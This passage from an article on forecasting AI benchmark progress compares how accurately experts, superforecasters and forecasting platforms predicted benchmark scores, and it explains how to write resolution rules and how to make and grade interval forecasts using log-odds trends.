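| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
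| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts forecast more accurately than the superforecasters on all four AI questions. But AI progress was fast on each, so anyone who always predicts fast progress would have done well. The climate questions suggest that optimism about technology contributed to the experts' AI results. Experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters there, and their forecasts were less accurate. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. Experts were also further off on carbon capture.

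Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Members of the public did far worse, matching the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. The median of many participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first at forecasting AI benchmarks, followed by the tournament's experts, its superforecasters and Hypermind. The tournament asked about 2024 and he was writing in 2023, so he graded it against Metaculus's newer forecasts instead of actual results. Those forecasts gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would pass the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would pass the experts'. If the percentiles were well calibrated, these chances would average about 5%.

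Hypermind's forecasters overlooked public information. In July 2022 their median forecast for the following year's MMLU score was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing models would give 74.2%. Some experts, by contrast, have private information. One participant in both contests skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months before its release. Others with such knowledge might still submit forecasts, which would make experts look better at forecasting than they are.

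In the AI 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. The two groups were similarly accurate, and the small difference between them was not statistically significant.

### Judgement and extrapolation

In the 2022 tournament, individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median forecast may have been more accurate than assuming no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend. However, many of the 38 questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and assuming no change works well for those.

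Forecasting that scores will stay the same works badly for AI benchmarks. On the four percentage-scored tests in the AI 2025 survey, assuming no change from the scores known after o3's announcement gives an average error of 30 points. The survey's median forecasts were off by an average of 10 points.

Extending an S-curve can also fail badly. The fits to the AIME practice problems described earlier can serve as a backtest, which is a forecast made with only the data available at some past date. They predict the following scores for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 91%.

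| Last score used in the fit | Predicted score for August 2025 | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 38% | +53 |
| September 2024 | 69% | +22 |
| December 2024 | 85% | +6 |

On either scale, the July fit did worse than Hypermind's forecasters did on MATH, because it relied on the slow trend from before reasoning models. Two months later, adding a single new score cut the error by more than half.

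Trends across many tests have been steadier. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line through capability scores up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's scores. In Epoch AI's comparison of growth curves, using one line for reasoning models and another for other models predicted best, but a forecaster in early 2024 could not have known to use separate lines.

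An index trend can also help forecast scores on a single benchmark. Suppose the best model has an ECI of 145 and the frontier rises by 14 points over the next year. With the slopes and difficulties that Epoch published, the expected score rises from 48% to 95% on ARC-AGI, and from 49% to 75% on WeirdML. A forecaster who looked only at current scores would miss this difference in expected gains, because the two scores start out nearly equal. The method is weakest for new benchmarks because their slopes are still uncertain.

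### Writing the resolution rule

A resolution rule states which result will settle a forecast. For a question about an imaginary benchmark, it might read as follows.

"The outcome is the highest score that the named tester publishes by 31 January 2028 for any model publicly released by 31 December 2027. The model must take version 2 of the test in the tester's standard harness, without web access, for no more than $100 a task."

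Naming the harness prevents a dispute like the one over GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Stating whether tools are allowed matters just as much. GPT-4 with a tool for running code reached 84.3% on MATH in August 2023, about 15 points above the no-tools record from two months earlier. In Barnett (2021), *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025*, the calculator ban appeared only in a comment after the question had opened, and forecasters later disagreed about whether a similar question had the same ban.

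OSWorld shows why the benchmark version matters. Its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and a tenth of them rely on live web pages. The survey's organisers first settled the question at 66.3% and later revised this to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecaster's error. If a tester corrects a benchmark before the deadline, the rule could require rescoring saved answers on the questions both versions share.

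Forecasts about tests whose questions change regularly need a rule about which set of questions counts. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, so LEAP's question on that benchmark can't resolve below 33%, even if later sets are harder. If a model's expected score is 25% and differences in difficulty between quarterly sets give its scores a standard deviation of 5 points, its best score over four quarters will average about 30%. Naming one quarter in advance avoids this upward bias.

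The rule should also name a substitute tester in case the first one stops running the benchmark. Cancelling the question instead would exclude from the grading the benchmarks that people abandon, often because scores are near the ceiling.

### Making and grading a forecast

The starting score should come from the tester and harness named in the rule. Suppose it is 40%, the ceiling is 95% and the trend is 1.5 log-odds units a year. Dividing 40% by the ceiling gives 42%, or −0.32 in log-odds. Adding 1.5 for one year of growth gives 1.18, which converts back to a score of 73% once the ceiling is reapplied.

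Past errors give a first estimate of the interval. The log-odds errors in the table of contests have a root mean square of 0.84, using the minimum possible value for the LiveCodeBench Pro error. If errors follow a normal distribution, an 80% interval extends 1.28 × 0.84, or 1.08 log-odds units, on each side of the forecast, which gives a range of 50% to 86%.

The forecaster should then list possible new methods, add an allowance for unlisted ones and consider whether anyone will run the test. These steps usually justify raising the forecast's upper limit, since the largest errors have been underestimates. The forecaster should also check the limits of the scale, because some respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the estimated theoretical maximum.

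The record should also include the date of each forecast. Metaculus users' final forecast on Barnett's question was 95% and the outcome was 94.8%, but they made that forecast when the question closed, so it is weak evidence of how well they could predict a year ahead.

For grading, one standard measure is the interval score, where lower is better. For an 80% interval, it is

interval width + 10 × distance by which the outcome falls outside

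If the outcome is 80%, an interval of 50% to 86% scores 36 and a wider one of 40% to 92% scores 52. If the outcome is 90%, the narrower interval scores 36 + 10 × 4 = 76 and the wider one still scores 52. On average, forecasters get the best score by giving the interval they believe.

The median forecast needs to be compared separately with no-change and trend forecasts made from the same starting data. One question isn't enough to tell which forecaster is better. Even a dozen mathematics tests may provide little more evidence than one if a single new training method raises all their scores.
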